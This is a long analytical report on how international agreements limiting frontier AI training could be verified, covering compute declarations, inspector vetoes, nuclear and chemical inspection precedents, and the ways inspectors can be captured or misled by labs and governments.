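# Keeping AI inspectors independent, and detecting collusion between AI labs and their governments

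## What an AI inspector would check, and who could mislead one

Verification means checking, by agreed or national means, whether a party is keeping an agreement. Arms-control inspectors have done this for decades with missiles, nuclear material and chemical weapons. Researchers now ask whether states could do the same for advanced artificial intelligence (AI), if they ever agree to limit it. An AI inspector would often work with escorts from the state under suspicion, in a data centre on its territory, examining machines that the operators know far better. Verification would therefore depend as much on whether inspectors can investigate and report freely as on whether the technical checks work.

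A modern AI model is made in a training run, in which many thousands of specialised chips spend weeks or months processing data and adjusting the model's internal numbers. Inspectors would learn very little from looking at those numbers. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, current techniques for interpreting a model's inner workings cannot reliably prove anything about it to an outsider. The board is more hopeful about checking computing power, or "compute". Frontier training needs enormous amounts of it, the buildings are large and visible, operations per second can be measured, and a single company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

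### A pact on large training runs

Suppose two states, A and B, sign a testing pact. Neither will let a lab start a training run above an agreed size until the lab's best existing model has passed an agreed set of safety tests. A lab here means any organisation that develops advanced AI models, private or state-run. If the agreed size is 10^26 arithmetic operations, a lab with 30,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 operations a second, would need a little over three months to reach it.

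An outsider must be able to check whether a lab has followed the rule. "Train safely" is too vague to check, but "No training run above 10^26 operations without a test record" almost meets this standard.

Each side then declares its sites, chips, models and computing jobs. Suppose B declares one site with 50,000 chips. Over a hundred days those chips supply 5 million chip-days, which B must account for: 2 million on a training run that stayed under the limit, 2.7 million on answering customers' queries, and 0.3 million idle or under repair. The inspectors count chips, sample the job records, compare the electricity use with the declared work and read the test results. A forbidden run needs 2.9 million chip-days, which is far more than the declared idle time but just under the idle time and customer service combined. B could therefore hide a run by misreporting both, so the inspectors would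 want good evidence that the customers exist. Monitoring devices on the chips or the cables might supply some of it.

Those checks cover only what B chose to declare. The inspectors also have to search for what B left out, which is harder if the chips are spread over many sites. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, deliberately assume that labs will learn to split one training run among many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. Ten undeclared halls of 3,000 chips would then do the work of one hall of 30,000. A lab in B might also rent capacity in a third country, a loophole that the UN board mentions. Even if B is honest and opens every hall it has, it will not have shown that there are no others.

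National technical means (a state's own satellites, sensors and signals collection) help with the search and don't need the other side's permission. But Harack and colleagues think they reveal only large-scale features, such as new data centres and power lines, and little about what the chips in those data centres are computing. Finding that out requires the host's cooperation.

The testing pact is hypothetical but plausible. The UN board describes a scheme in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the companies that rent out compute confirm the notice before releasing the chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) want a much stricter coalition, led by the United States and China, that would cap the scale of training, restrict dangerous AI research, and track chips to support these limits.

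Experts disagree about how close these checks are to working. Harack and colleagues judge that compliance with rules on data-centre computation cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The UN board reports that expert estimates for the necessary hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Besides mechanisms in the chips, the board lists audits by people, records that cryptography makes hard to falsify, and protection for employees who report on their employers. Until the hardware matures, inspection will have to rely more on audits and employees' reports.

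### Three parties and what can go wrong between them

The inspectorate, which might be an international agency or another state, employs or directs the inspectors. The host state is where the inspection takes place, and the lab runs the machines. If the inspectors are nationals or officials of some other state, that state is the sending state.

An inspector can come to serve the host because of bribery or blackmail, or for more ordinary reasons, such as hoping for a later job or wanting to stay welcome. Wanting to stay welcome is a particular worry with embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing access to work inside a lab. Under the testing pact, a compromised inspector might accept B's customer records without asking to see any customers.

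An inspector can also serve the interests of the state that sent them. Inspectors from state A may photograph chip layouts in state B that have nothing to do with training limits, or they may report an ambiguous log as a breach because their government wants to leave the pact. Once B can plausibly call the inspectors spies, it has a credible excuse to refuse them access, and other states may not believe them when they find a real breach.

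The hardest case is when a lab and its government together deceive an honest inspector. This is one form of collusion, which is a secret arrangement to defeat verification. Another is a bargain between an inspector and the inspected. The lab and government need not forge much, because selective disclosure, meaning true but incomplete information that leads the inspector to a false conclusion, may be enough. For example, the lab could hand over genuine logs from the declared site and the ministry could confirm that they are the lab's, without either mentioning a second site.

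Collusion is especially harmful because it undermines the inspector's easiest check, comparing what two parties say. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a one in ten chance that the lab would lie about a run, and a one in ten chance that the ministry would confirm such a lie. If they decide separately, the chance that the lab lies and the ministry confirms it is one in a hundred. If they decide together, it can be as high as one in ten, in which case the ministry's confirmation adds nothing. A lab that also deceives its own government is a lesser problem for the inspector, because the government then has its own reasons to want the truth.

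### Why a government would cover for a lab

A government's obvious motive for shielding its lab is strategic advantage. President Trump told reporters in November 2026 that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to *Bessent*, a report for The Epoch Times (Frudd, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. China's current five-year plan refers to seizing the "commanding heights" of science and technology, as the American security-policy magazine War on the Rocks (2026) noted. If a government that sees AI this way finds its leading lab in breach of the testing pact, it has to choose between reporting the lab and keeping the lead. Contracts add to the motive, because if the army or the tax office already relies on the lab's models, a public finding against the lab is a problem for the government too.

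Classified work is harder to inspect, because it gives even an honest government a reason to keep inspectors out. Harack and colleagues assume that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes, and that future treaties may have to cover even those uses. They describe a "transparency-security tradeoff", in which the openness that would prove compliance may also make the state less secure. If B keeps inspectors out of one hall, they can't tell from outside whether it contains a forbidden training run or the routine work of B's signals intelligence service.

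The lab itself may have no say. In both the United States and China, a company with classified contracts cannot lawfully show that work to foreigners, whatever its managers would prefer. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that the Chinese government also has wide authority over its technology firms. It has already sent officials to labs to discuss holding back the release of the most advanced models. A government with that authority can make its labs comply with a pact or order them to help break it. Inspectors who assume every lab colludes willingly will misjudge some of the people they interview.

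### Three kinds of regime

Two states can inspect each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Harack and colleagues attribute that treaty in part to new ways of verifying missiles. Under the testing pact, A's officials would visit B's data centres and B's would visit A's. Inspectors employed by the rival government are unlikely to be lenient towards the host. The threat to their independence is loyalty to the state that sent them, so hosts insist on a say over which named individuals may come, a procedure known as designation.

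Fear of the other side's inspectors can also lead negotiators to narrow what an agreement covers. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests, which would have required intrusive verification, and an article in War on the Rocks recommends the episode to anyone now designing limits on AI. Negotiators of an AI testing pact could likewise cover only data centres large enough to see from orbit. Such a pact would be easy to verify, but it would also be easy to get around if training across many small sites works.

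Inspectors could work for an international agency instead of a rival state, as they do at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical ones. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) draws two lessons for AI from these agencies. The agency needs strong technical expertise of its own, and states join more readily when membership brings benefits, such as help with peaceful uses of the technology. Both lessons make independence harder, because most of the expertise is in the labs and countries that the agency would inspect, and the members that supply its money and staff can withhold them. The UN board, which has no reason to disparage international bodies, concedes that rivals may struggle to find an auditor they all trust, and it treats this as an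 argument for building checks into hardware.

Each country could instead police its own labs and tell the other what it finds. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a mild version of this, "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China share information on emerging threats and on ways to detect dangerous capabilities, while each builds up its own safety work. Self-policing is the easiest arrangement to start because nobody crosses a border, but it is also the weakest form of verification because the inspector works for the host state from the outset. If country B's national body reports that all of B's labs passed their tests, country A cannot tell whether they did or whether the body colluded with them, and would have to rely on satellites and spies.

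Under a testing pact, the American or Chinese government might also pass on a false assurance in good faith, because its national body may not know the truth. Lee and Hedlin write that no US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that the main federal testing centre has a budget of about 15 million dollars a year, against almost 90 million for its British counterpart. China has more regulation but no single expert body. Several agencies divide the oversight between them, and many of the most experienced technical people work in private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's best models, let alone its internal records.

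### The position in December 2026

No agreement yet gives anyone the right to inspect an AI data centre in another country. The United States and China have only a dialogue. The Chinese government presented it as an outcome of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* noted that the United States made no parallel statement at the time. The first session took place in September within the two countries' trade talks, as a Chinese commerce ministry spokesman confirmed in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

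President Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House fact sheet announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with a meeting by November, and a bilateral channel for incidents. *Urgent* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, listed the same two items but used the term artificial intelligence. Both commitments are modest. War on the Rocks points out that neither includes verification or enforcement, and classes both as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, like the Washington-Moscow hotline of 1963, that make rivals less opaque to each other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements, as of 17 November, on who would staff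 the channel or what would follow an alert.

American officials describe the aim as managing shared risks without giving up the lead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the talks, said on 10 November that he wanted a relationship of "balance and reciprocity" and expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) also reports his warning against illusions about the differences between the two countries. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reports that Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Frudd reports that after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump spoke more warmly of working together on "moderate regulations for safety purposes".

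Chinese officials want the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun presents dialogue with the United States as part of a relationship based on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reports that his colleague Mao Ning, asked about an AI declaration by the United States and nine other countries, called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed, exclusive circles. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It also describes Chinese ministries' opposition to new American rules,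 three days old at the time, that restrict remote access to advanced chips.

The American and Chinese governments both ask for reciprocity, but neither has publicly proposed inspections. A global agency would face the American objection to global regulation, and a club of like-minded states would face the Chinese objection to exclusive circles. If inspections ever happen, a two-state arrangement or a pair of national bodies would probably be closer to current policy than an IAEA for AI.

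The November meetings made a little progress. Trump and Xi talked for about an hour on 19 November, and the next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. Compared with the testing pact, the agreement lacks a definition of its key term, a declaration and a way to check compliance.

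One Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the AI dialogue's second session, but no public account of the session seems to have appeared by early December. The joint statement that Trump, Xi and President Putin of Russia issued that month covered UN reform, nuclear risk, energy supplies and international courts. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) does not include AI in its list of those topics. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

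Outside government the discussion has gone further. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed that the dialogue turn next to what developers must do before they release a system, a subject close to that of the testing pact. On the same day, 24 November, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by twelve authors, several of them Chinese. They argue that verification would let each country take on shared safety commitments with more confidence that the other was keeping them, so the two could cooperate on a wider range of risks. Verification first requires turning general goals into concrete claims that someone can check.

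Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to checking, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. These correspond roughly to the UN board's audits by people, hard-to-falsify cryptographic records, and special hardware or jointly built data centres. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding practical ones both countries accept will take more research, testing, and work with the authorities and companies concerned. Proofs and special hardware would mean that everyone has to take an inspector's word for fewer things. But under the testing pact, a flawless proof about 50,000 declared chips would not show whether B has another 30,000 elsewhere.

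## Choosing inspectors: host vetoes, nationality and intelligence ties

State B has to admit inspectors before they can count its chips. Designation, the host's right to accept or reject named inspectors, helps to keep out spies, but a host can also use it to reject people because they are good at their work. Iran has used its veto on some of the IAEA's most experienced inspectors. Iraq had no veto in the 1990s, and American intelligence reportedly used the inspections there for its own purposes. A testing pact between A and B would be vulnerable to both problems.

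### How a state accepts or refuses an inspector

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement from the early 1970s, INFCIRC/153, governs inspections in most states without nuclear weapons. Paragraph 9 requires the state's consent to each inspector, and paragraphs 85 and 86 set out how the agency obtains it. The Director General writes to the state with an official's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to answer. If the state accepts, the Director General may designate the official, and the state must grant any visa as quickly as possible. If the state objects, whether at that point or later, the Director General proposes someone else.

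The Additional Protocol, a supplement that the IAEA's board approved in 1997, mainly widened inspectors' access, but its Article 11 also simplified the steps for designating them. The US State Department explained the article to the Senate in *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2002). The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has its own designation rules in its *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

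| | IAEA model agreement | Additional Protocol | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposes | The Director General, name by name | The Director General, by notifying the state that the board has approved an official | The Technical Secretariat, which sends its list to every member |
| Time to object | 30 days | Three months | 30 days after the state acknowledges the list |
| If the state stays silent | The official cannot serve there | The official can serve there | The official can serve there |
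| Later objections | At any time | At any time | At any time, with effect after 30 days, but never against a team already announced |
| Repeated refusals | The Director General can take them to the board | As in the model agreement | The Director General must take them to the Executive Council |

Under the model agreement, a ministry can keep an inspector out by leaving a letter unanswered. The two later texts require the state to refuse openly. The chemical annex still has a small gap, because its 30-day period for refusing starts only when the state acknowledges the list. The state must do this "immediately", but the annex sets no fallback date if it doesn't. An AI pact could start the period when the inspectorate sends the names.

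The rule about announced teams matters more. In both the nuclear and chemical regimes, the inspection notice names the inspectors. Suppose B learns on Monday that the team arriving on Thursday includes the one person who can interpret its job records. Under the IAEA's model agreement, B can object on Monday afternoon, and nothing in the designation clauses protects Thursday's visit. Under the chemical annex, B must accept that person for the visit, and its objection takes effect a month later.

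None of the three texts requires a state to give reasons, so an inspectorate can't easily show that a host is refusing people because they are competent. Its only remedy is political. The IAEA's board considers repeated refusals that would impede inspections "with a view to appropriate action", which the agreement doesn't define. The chemical annex goes a little further by requiring each state to accept enough inspectors to allow for availability and rotation. The Director-General must refer refusals that prevent this or otherwise hamper the work. But a state's only firm duty is to accept enough inspectors, and it can do that by accepting many generalists and refusing the few people who know its equipment.

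Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's annex, when one state's facility stands on another's territory, both states must have accepted every member of the inspection team. This situation would be common for AI, because labs often build or rent data centres abroad. If each state independently objected to three in ten proposed inspectors, only about half the list would remain. A pact could prevent this by giving the veto to the host state alone, but the lab's home government would then have to trust the host to decide who sees the lab's secrets.

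Hosts have reason to scrutinize proposed inspectors, because the protections that let inspectors report freely from a hostile country would also be useful to a spy. Under the chemical annex, inspectors have much the same inviolability as diplomats. Nobody may search their papers, and they may send coded messages to headquarters.

### Lists between rivals

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF), the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged lists of up to 200 proposed inspectors each, one day after the treaty took effect. Each side had 20 days to review the other's list. Inspectors had to be citizens of the inspecting side. Monitors who would live for months outside a missile plant were on a separate list, and the host could strike anyone on it whom it found unacceptable. The 1991 START treaty, on long-range weapons, also required each side to submit its inspectors' names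 in advance, for a larger set of inspections.

Such lists let the inspecting state choose whom to send for each visit from a pool the host has already cleared. They also discourage abuse of the veto, because if B strikes A's best analyst of computing records from the list, A can strike B's. The IAEA cannot threaten Iran with comparable retaliation. Retaliation would leave both sides worse informed, and the threat of it only works if each side wants to see the other's sites at least as much as it wants to hide its own.

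### What Iran did with its veto

Iran became bound by the model agreement's rules when the IAEA's *Agreement Between Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency* came into force on 15 May 1974. It first used the veto on a large scale in January 2007, when it refused 38 inspectors a month after the UN Security Council imposed sanctions over its uranium enrichment. Press reports at the time linked the refused inspectors to Western countries that had pushed for the sanctions. The IAEA discussed the refusals with Iran but said publicly that it still had enough designated inspectors to do its work, so judged by numbers alone, the refusals had not impeded inspections.

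In June 2010 Iran barred two more inspectors, accusing them of a false report about equipment that had gone missing from a laboratory in Tehran. The IAEA stood by the report, and in its next quarterly update on Iran it complained that repeated objections to inspectors with experience of the country's facilities were hampering inspection. This was worse for independence than the 2007 barring of 38 inspectors, who seem to have lost access because of their nationality. The two were barred for what they wrote, so any colleague who wanted to keep working on Iran could see that an unwelcome report might get them barred too.

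The most damaging step came in September 2023, when Iran withdrew its acceptance of several experienced IAEA inspectors, having recently removed another. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, announced the withdrawal without giving a figure, but news agencies, citing diplomats, put it at eight. According to Grossi, the inspectors included some of the agency's leading enrichment experts, and Iran had removed about a third of the agency's core group of most experienced inspectors for the country. If both figures are right, that group had about two dozen members.

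Iranian officials replied that more than a hundred other inspectors were still designated, that the agreement gave Iran the right to object to inspectors, and that the United States and its European allies had been using the IAEA's board for political ends. Grossi accepted that Iran had this right but objected to how Iran had used it. The two sides' numbers can both be right, because the eight inspectors were a small fraction of those allowed into Iran but a large fraction of those who knew its enrichment plants well.

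An inspector's knowledge of a particular site is hard to replace. In January 2023, inspectors on an unannounced visit to Iran's underground enrichment plant at Fordow found that Iran had changed the connections between two groups of centrifuges without declaring it. To notice the change, they had to know how the centrifuges were supposed to be connected. Data centres change faster than enrichment plants, and an inspector who has watched one cluster for two years will notice a rerouted cable or an odd gap in the records sooner than an equally qualified newcomer.

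Political pressure achieved little. In June 2024 the board called on Iran to reverse the withdrawals. That November Iran offered to consider four additional experienced inspectors, and in 2025 it suspended all cooperation with the agency.

An AI pact could improve on this by setting a minimum number of accepted inspectors for each specialism. B might refuse any individual without giving reasons, as long as it always had, say, six accepted people qualified to examine chips, six to read cluster records and six to judge safety tests. If it fell below six in any group, the inspectorate could send a qualified person on a temporary designation. The IAEA's model agreement already allows temporary designations when a new agreement takes effect and the ordinary procedure would take too long. B could still refuse people it thinks are spies, but it could no longer use its veto to leave the teams without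 a particular skill.

### When inspectors served the states that sent them

The opposite failure happened in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Governments lent UNSCOM most of its experts and kept paying them. They also lent equipment, including an American U-2 spy plane that photographed Iraq. Because Iraq was hiding material from the inspectors, UNSCOM also wanted intelligence, and the United States, Britain, Israel and others supplied it.

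As the defeated party, Iraq had to admit any inspector UNSCOM sent. It accused American inspectors of spying and expelled them in the autumn of 1997. UNSCOM responded by withdrawing most of the others. Many outsiders thought the accusation was a pretext, since Iraq had plenty to hide.

By then some inspectors were carrying radio scanners to listen for the Iraqi security units that UNSCOM believed were moving forbidden material and documents ahead of inspections. UNSCOM could not decrypt and translate the recordings by itself, so it depended on the governments that had lent the people and machines. In 1998 American intelligence replaced the hand-carried scanners with an automated system of its own.

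In January 1999, weeks after American and British air strikes had ended UNSCOM's work in Iraq, the Washington Post and the Boston Globe reported that UNSCOM had helped the United States eavesdrop on the security apparatus around Saddam Hussein. In March, Barton Gellman of the Post reported that American agencies had hidden listening equipment in the system that relayed pictures from UNSCOM's monitoring cameras, and had used it for years to intercept Iraqi military communications without UNSCOM's knowledge.

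The people involved disagreed about what happened. American officials acknowledged that they had helped UNSCOM break through Iraqi concealment, at its request, but denied that the purpose was to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who then led UNSCOM, insisted that he had approved only work that served disarmament. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer, had run much of UNSCOM's effort against concealment before resigning in August 1998. He said that the Americans had taken over the eavesdropping for their own purposes and that Butler had let them. The office of Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, said it had no evidence for the allegations, although the first reports had attributed suspicions to his own advisers. Butler's predecessor, the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States and other governments had tried to use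 the inspections to learn things outside the mandate, including Saddam Hussein's whereabouts.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The units suspected of hiding weapons also guarded Iraq's president, so anyone who eavesdropped on them for disarmament purposes also learned about his protection. American officials could honestly call the eavesdropping a service to UNSCOM while their colleagues used it for something else. That overlap does not excuse what Gellman reported in March, which was that equipment had been used without the knowledge of the commission's leaders. The military analyst William Arkin argued in the Post that the targets of the December 1998 strikes, which included Iraq's security services, reflected detailed knowledge gained from inspections. If he was right, Iraq's accusations of spying were true, even though it had lied about much else.

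Computing records have the same double use as those radio messages. Under the testing pact, A's inspectors would need to know how many chips in B ran which jobs and for how long. A's government would learn from the same figures how efficient B's chips are, how busy B's labs are and perhaps how much of their capacity B's army has rented.

### What the UN changed

After UNSCOM's inspections collapsed, a UN panel under the Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim recommended in early 1999 that a new inspectorate take information from intelligence agencies but give them none in return. That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its staff were to be international civil servants under Article 100 of the UN Charter, which forbids them to seek or accept instructions from any government. The Council also asked that they be recruited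 from as wide a range of countries as possible and trained in Iraqi culture as well as technical subjects.

Hans Blix, a Swede who had earlier run the IAEA, led the new body. He employed people on UN contracts and trained a reserve of inspectors from several dozen countries. A single official, a former deputy head of Canada's security service, handled tips from governments. UNMOVIC inspected in Iraq from November 2002 to March 2003. Saddam Hussein accused its inspectors of intelligence work too, but no evidence like that of 1999 has emerged against them.

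Independence had drawbacks. Veterans of UNSCOM complained that their successors lacked experience, and some new recruits had only a few weeks of training before they joined the reserve. The CIA later acknowledged that it had not passed on 21 of the 105 sites it considered most worth inspecting. It is unclear whether the one-way rule contributed to this, but an agency has less reason to risk its sources if it gets nothing back. The tips that inspectors did receive were often poor. Blix reported that they had led his teams to something of interest in only three cases, none of which involved weapons of mass destruction.

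UNMOVIC's rules also protected the host from the inspectors but gave the inspectors no protection. Blix said in 2004 that he had suspected the Americans of bugging his office and home. A government that can't place an intelligence officer inside an AI inspectorate may try to break into its computers instead.

### Four ways to staff an AI inspectorate

**The rival's officials** could do the inspecting, as they did under INF. B has almost no leverage over A's officials because they do not depend on it for pay or promotion. But much of the expertise they would need is in American and Chinese companies, so the two governments would have to borrow or hire experts from them.

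Espionage is the worst of the four risks, and it is worse than it was with missiles. An American who counted Soviet missiles at a base learned little about how to build one, but an engineer who reads the training code of B's best lab may memorize a method that would save months of work at home. If that engineer came from one of A's labs and plans to return there, the lab gains even if A's intelligence service is not involved. Rival officials therefore suit jobs that expose few secrets, such as counting chips, checking seals and watching loading doors.

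**International civil servants**, an agency's own staff, have a career and an oath that don't depend on one government, and they can build up knowledge over decades, as the IAEA's enrichment experts did. But a host may still object to their nationality. Iran seems to have refused inspectors by nationality in 2007, although they all worked for the IAEA. Governments may also pressure their own citizens. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges citizens to support state intelligence work, and American officials would surely cite it against any Chinese inspector. The host has more influence over an agency's inspectors than over a rival's officials, because inspectors who want to keep working in the country need the host to keep accepting them.

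Starting an agency from scratch would take years. It would have to compete for staff with labs that pay far more, and UNMOVIC's recruits show that an agency set up in a hurry can end up with inexperienced staff.

**Neutral nationals.** Inspectors from countries such as Switzerland, Singapore or Brazil would reduce the fear of spying if both sides regarded them as neutral. The Korean armistice of 1953 is a discouraging precedent. The UN side chose Sweden and Switzerland for the armistice's Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, and the Chinese and North Korean side chose Poland and Czechoslovakia. The members split along Cold War lines, and in 1956 the UN side made the inspection teams leave the South.

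Neutral specialists without ties to a lab are also scarce. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom a much smaller number, probably in the hundreds, are critical to frontier work. They started by counting the credited contributors to six recent families of models, all from American or Chinese companies. In that group, it is easier to find someone from a neutral country than someone without ties to a lab. The wider field is much larger, with about 70,000 people attending the leading AI conferences, but many academics also depend on the labs for research money, computing time or their students' future jobs.

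The shortage looks less severe once the work is divided up. Most of the testing pact's checks don't need anyone who could build a frontier model. Engineers at publicly funded supercomputing centres can read job records and power curves, telecoms engineers can trace cables, and people who have built commercial data centres know where someone might hide a few racks. Only the review of training code and safety tests needs the scarce skills. For that, an inspectorate could draw on government AI institutes in third countries, university groups that take no lab money, and former lab employees who have sold their shares and completed a cooling-off period. Thirty such people might be enough for a pact between two states. It would be sensible to start training them before anyone signs, since a neutral university group has little reason to learn how frontier training runs work unless someone pays it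 to.

**Mixed teams.** Argentina and Brazil have a working model. Both had pursued uranium enrichment outside international safeguards, partly under military governments, and each worried about the other. After a decade of improving relations, during which their presidents visited each other's nuclear sites, they set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991. ABACC has about a hundred inspectors, roughly half from each country, who inspect the other country's sites. Its small permanent secretariat is in Rio de Janeiro, with senior posts divided equally. Most of the inspectors work for national nuclear bodies and join ABACC for particular missions, during which they answer only to ABACC.

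ABACC's inspectors are experts from the nuclear industry, and the host government has little leverage over them because they come from the other country. But two friendly governments could still agree to overlook each other's violations. The IAEA partly guards against this by inspecting alongside ABACC and drawing its own conclusions, under a four-party agreement signed in December 1991.

An American-Chinese version of ABACC would begin with much less goodwill, since ABACC was created after Argentina and Brazil had reconciled. Its staff share an institution in Rio and can settle informally what American and Chinese officials would refer to their capitals. Mixed teams may also deadlock, so each half would need the right to file its own report. Even so, a mixed team looks like the best starting point for the testing pact. Neither government is likely to believe a report on the other's labs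 unless its own people took part, and there are too few neutral inspectors to do all the work. Each country's officials could count the chips and watch the doors at the other's sites, while neutral specialists cleared by both sides read the code. Including a few inspectors from other countries would also make it harder for the two governments to tolerate each other's cheating at everyone else's expense.

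### The draft from MIRI

The fullest published text for an AI inspectorate is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. The treaty relies mainly on each rival country's officials to inspect the other. A training run of more than 10^22 operations could start only with written approval from on-site inspectors representing both the United States and China, so either side could block it. The two countries would also place auditors inside selected high-risk organisations. Inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of a training facility, and the more sensitive facilities might give foreigners less physical access.

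The threshold is low enough that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about half a million dollars in 2025, would reach it in about a week. If 2,000 such runs started each year and each took two inspectors three days to check, the work would take 12,000 working days, or about 60 people full time. These inspectors would need the scarcest skills, because they would compare training code with a list of permitted techniques.

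For a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site on credible information, the draft instead requires both the inspected party and the party that requested the visit to approve the inspectors, and a technical body keeps lists of approved names. The draft takes challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but leaves out the convention's safeguards on how inspectors are designated. Its article on these visits sets no deadline for objecting to a name, has no rule on whether silence counts as approval, and does not stop a host from withdrawing its approval once it learns who is coming. The host must open the site within 24 hours of the call for an inspection, but a dispute over names could use up that time. If the host is the United States or China, it can also block the inspection, because the council that orders challenge inspections initially consists of those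 two states and decides by consensus.

The draft handles intelligence in nearly the opposite way to UNMOVIC. Its technical body must pass everything it receives or produces, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments, to support verification efforts that build on their intelligence agencies. By contrast, the IAEA's model agreement forbids the agency from sharing what it learns with any state, though it may give specific information to its board.

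There is a case for the MIRI approach between the two leading powers. UNSCOM's arrangement did damage because it was secret and served one side. If both governments openly receive the same files, neither can later claim that the inspectors deceived it, and each can check the other's conclusions. Third countries would fare much worse. A lab in France or India would have to show its code and training data to officials from the governments of its two strongest competitors, and the technical body could not keep the results from either government. Such countries might well demand inspectors of their own choosing, or at least a rule that inspectors tell Washington and Beijing only whether the inspected lab complied.

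## Paying and supervising inspectors

Once B has accepted a team, the inspectors still depend on someone for their pay, their next job and their next visit. Any of these dependencies can lead them to soften a report, even if nobody offers a bribe. Economists analysed such arrangements in the 1980s and 1990s with company auditors in mind, and a field experiment in India later tested some remedies on real auditors. When the inspected party is a state, the economic reasoning favours spending on repeat inspections rather than higher salaries.

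### Capture without a bribe

If the inspected party chooses and pays its auditor, an auditor who reports bad news may lose the client. The auditor may be able to avoid reporting bad news without inventing anything, by measuring when conditions are favorable or accepting an explanation that needed more questioning.

Inspectors who hope to work for a frontier lab have a reason to be agreeable long before they get an offer, since a lab can pay an engineer several times what a public agency can. In banking, a 2004 US law bars senior examiners, for a year after they leave their jobs, from taking pay from a bank they recently examined. Inspection firms can face the same temptation when a lab might buy them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than 5 billion dollars. Goodfire, which now assesses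 OpenAI's models, reportedly declined.

Friendship threatens independence most when inspectors stay at one site. They eat lunch with the lab's engineers, rely on them to explain the machines, and may come to share their view of which problems are worth recording. After a year, asking for proof that B's customers exist can feel like an insult.

Inspectors also want to be let in again. Iran barred two IAEA inspectors in 2010 over a report it disliked, and their colleagues could infer that they might be barred for the same reason. A small organisation that only examines frontier models may fear losing access more than losing a fee.

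### When a false report is worth buying

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) set out the standard model of this problem. A principal wants a job done, an agent does it and knows how hard it is, and a supervisor sometimes finds out what the agent knows. The agent would like some of those findings to stay hidden and can share the benefit with the supervisor. To get an honest report, the principal must therefore reward the supervisor for bad news by at least as much as the agent would pay for silence. Tirole concluded that collusion between agent and supervisor can greatly reduce both the supervisor's effort and the information that reaches the principal. In the testing pact, the inspector is the supervisor, B and its lab are the agent, and the states relying on the report are the principal.

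Supervisors can still be worth employing. *Monitoring and Collusion with "Soft" Information* (1999) reports that Tirole's later work showed this for cases where side payments are costly to arrange and the supervisor's evidence is "hard", meaning that others can verify it, though the supervisor can hide it. A sealed meter reading is hard evidence in this sense, unlike an inspector's feeling that the engineers were evasive. The condition about side payments is more worrying, because an intelligence service can move money secretly at little cost and a lab can openly offer a retiring inspector a job.

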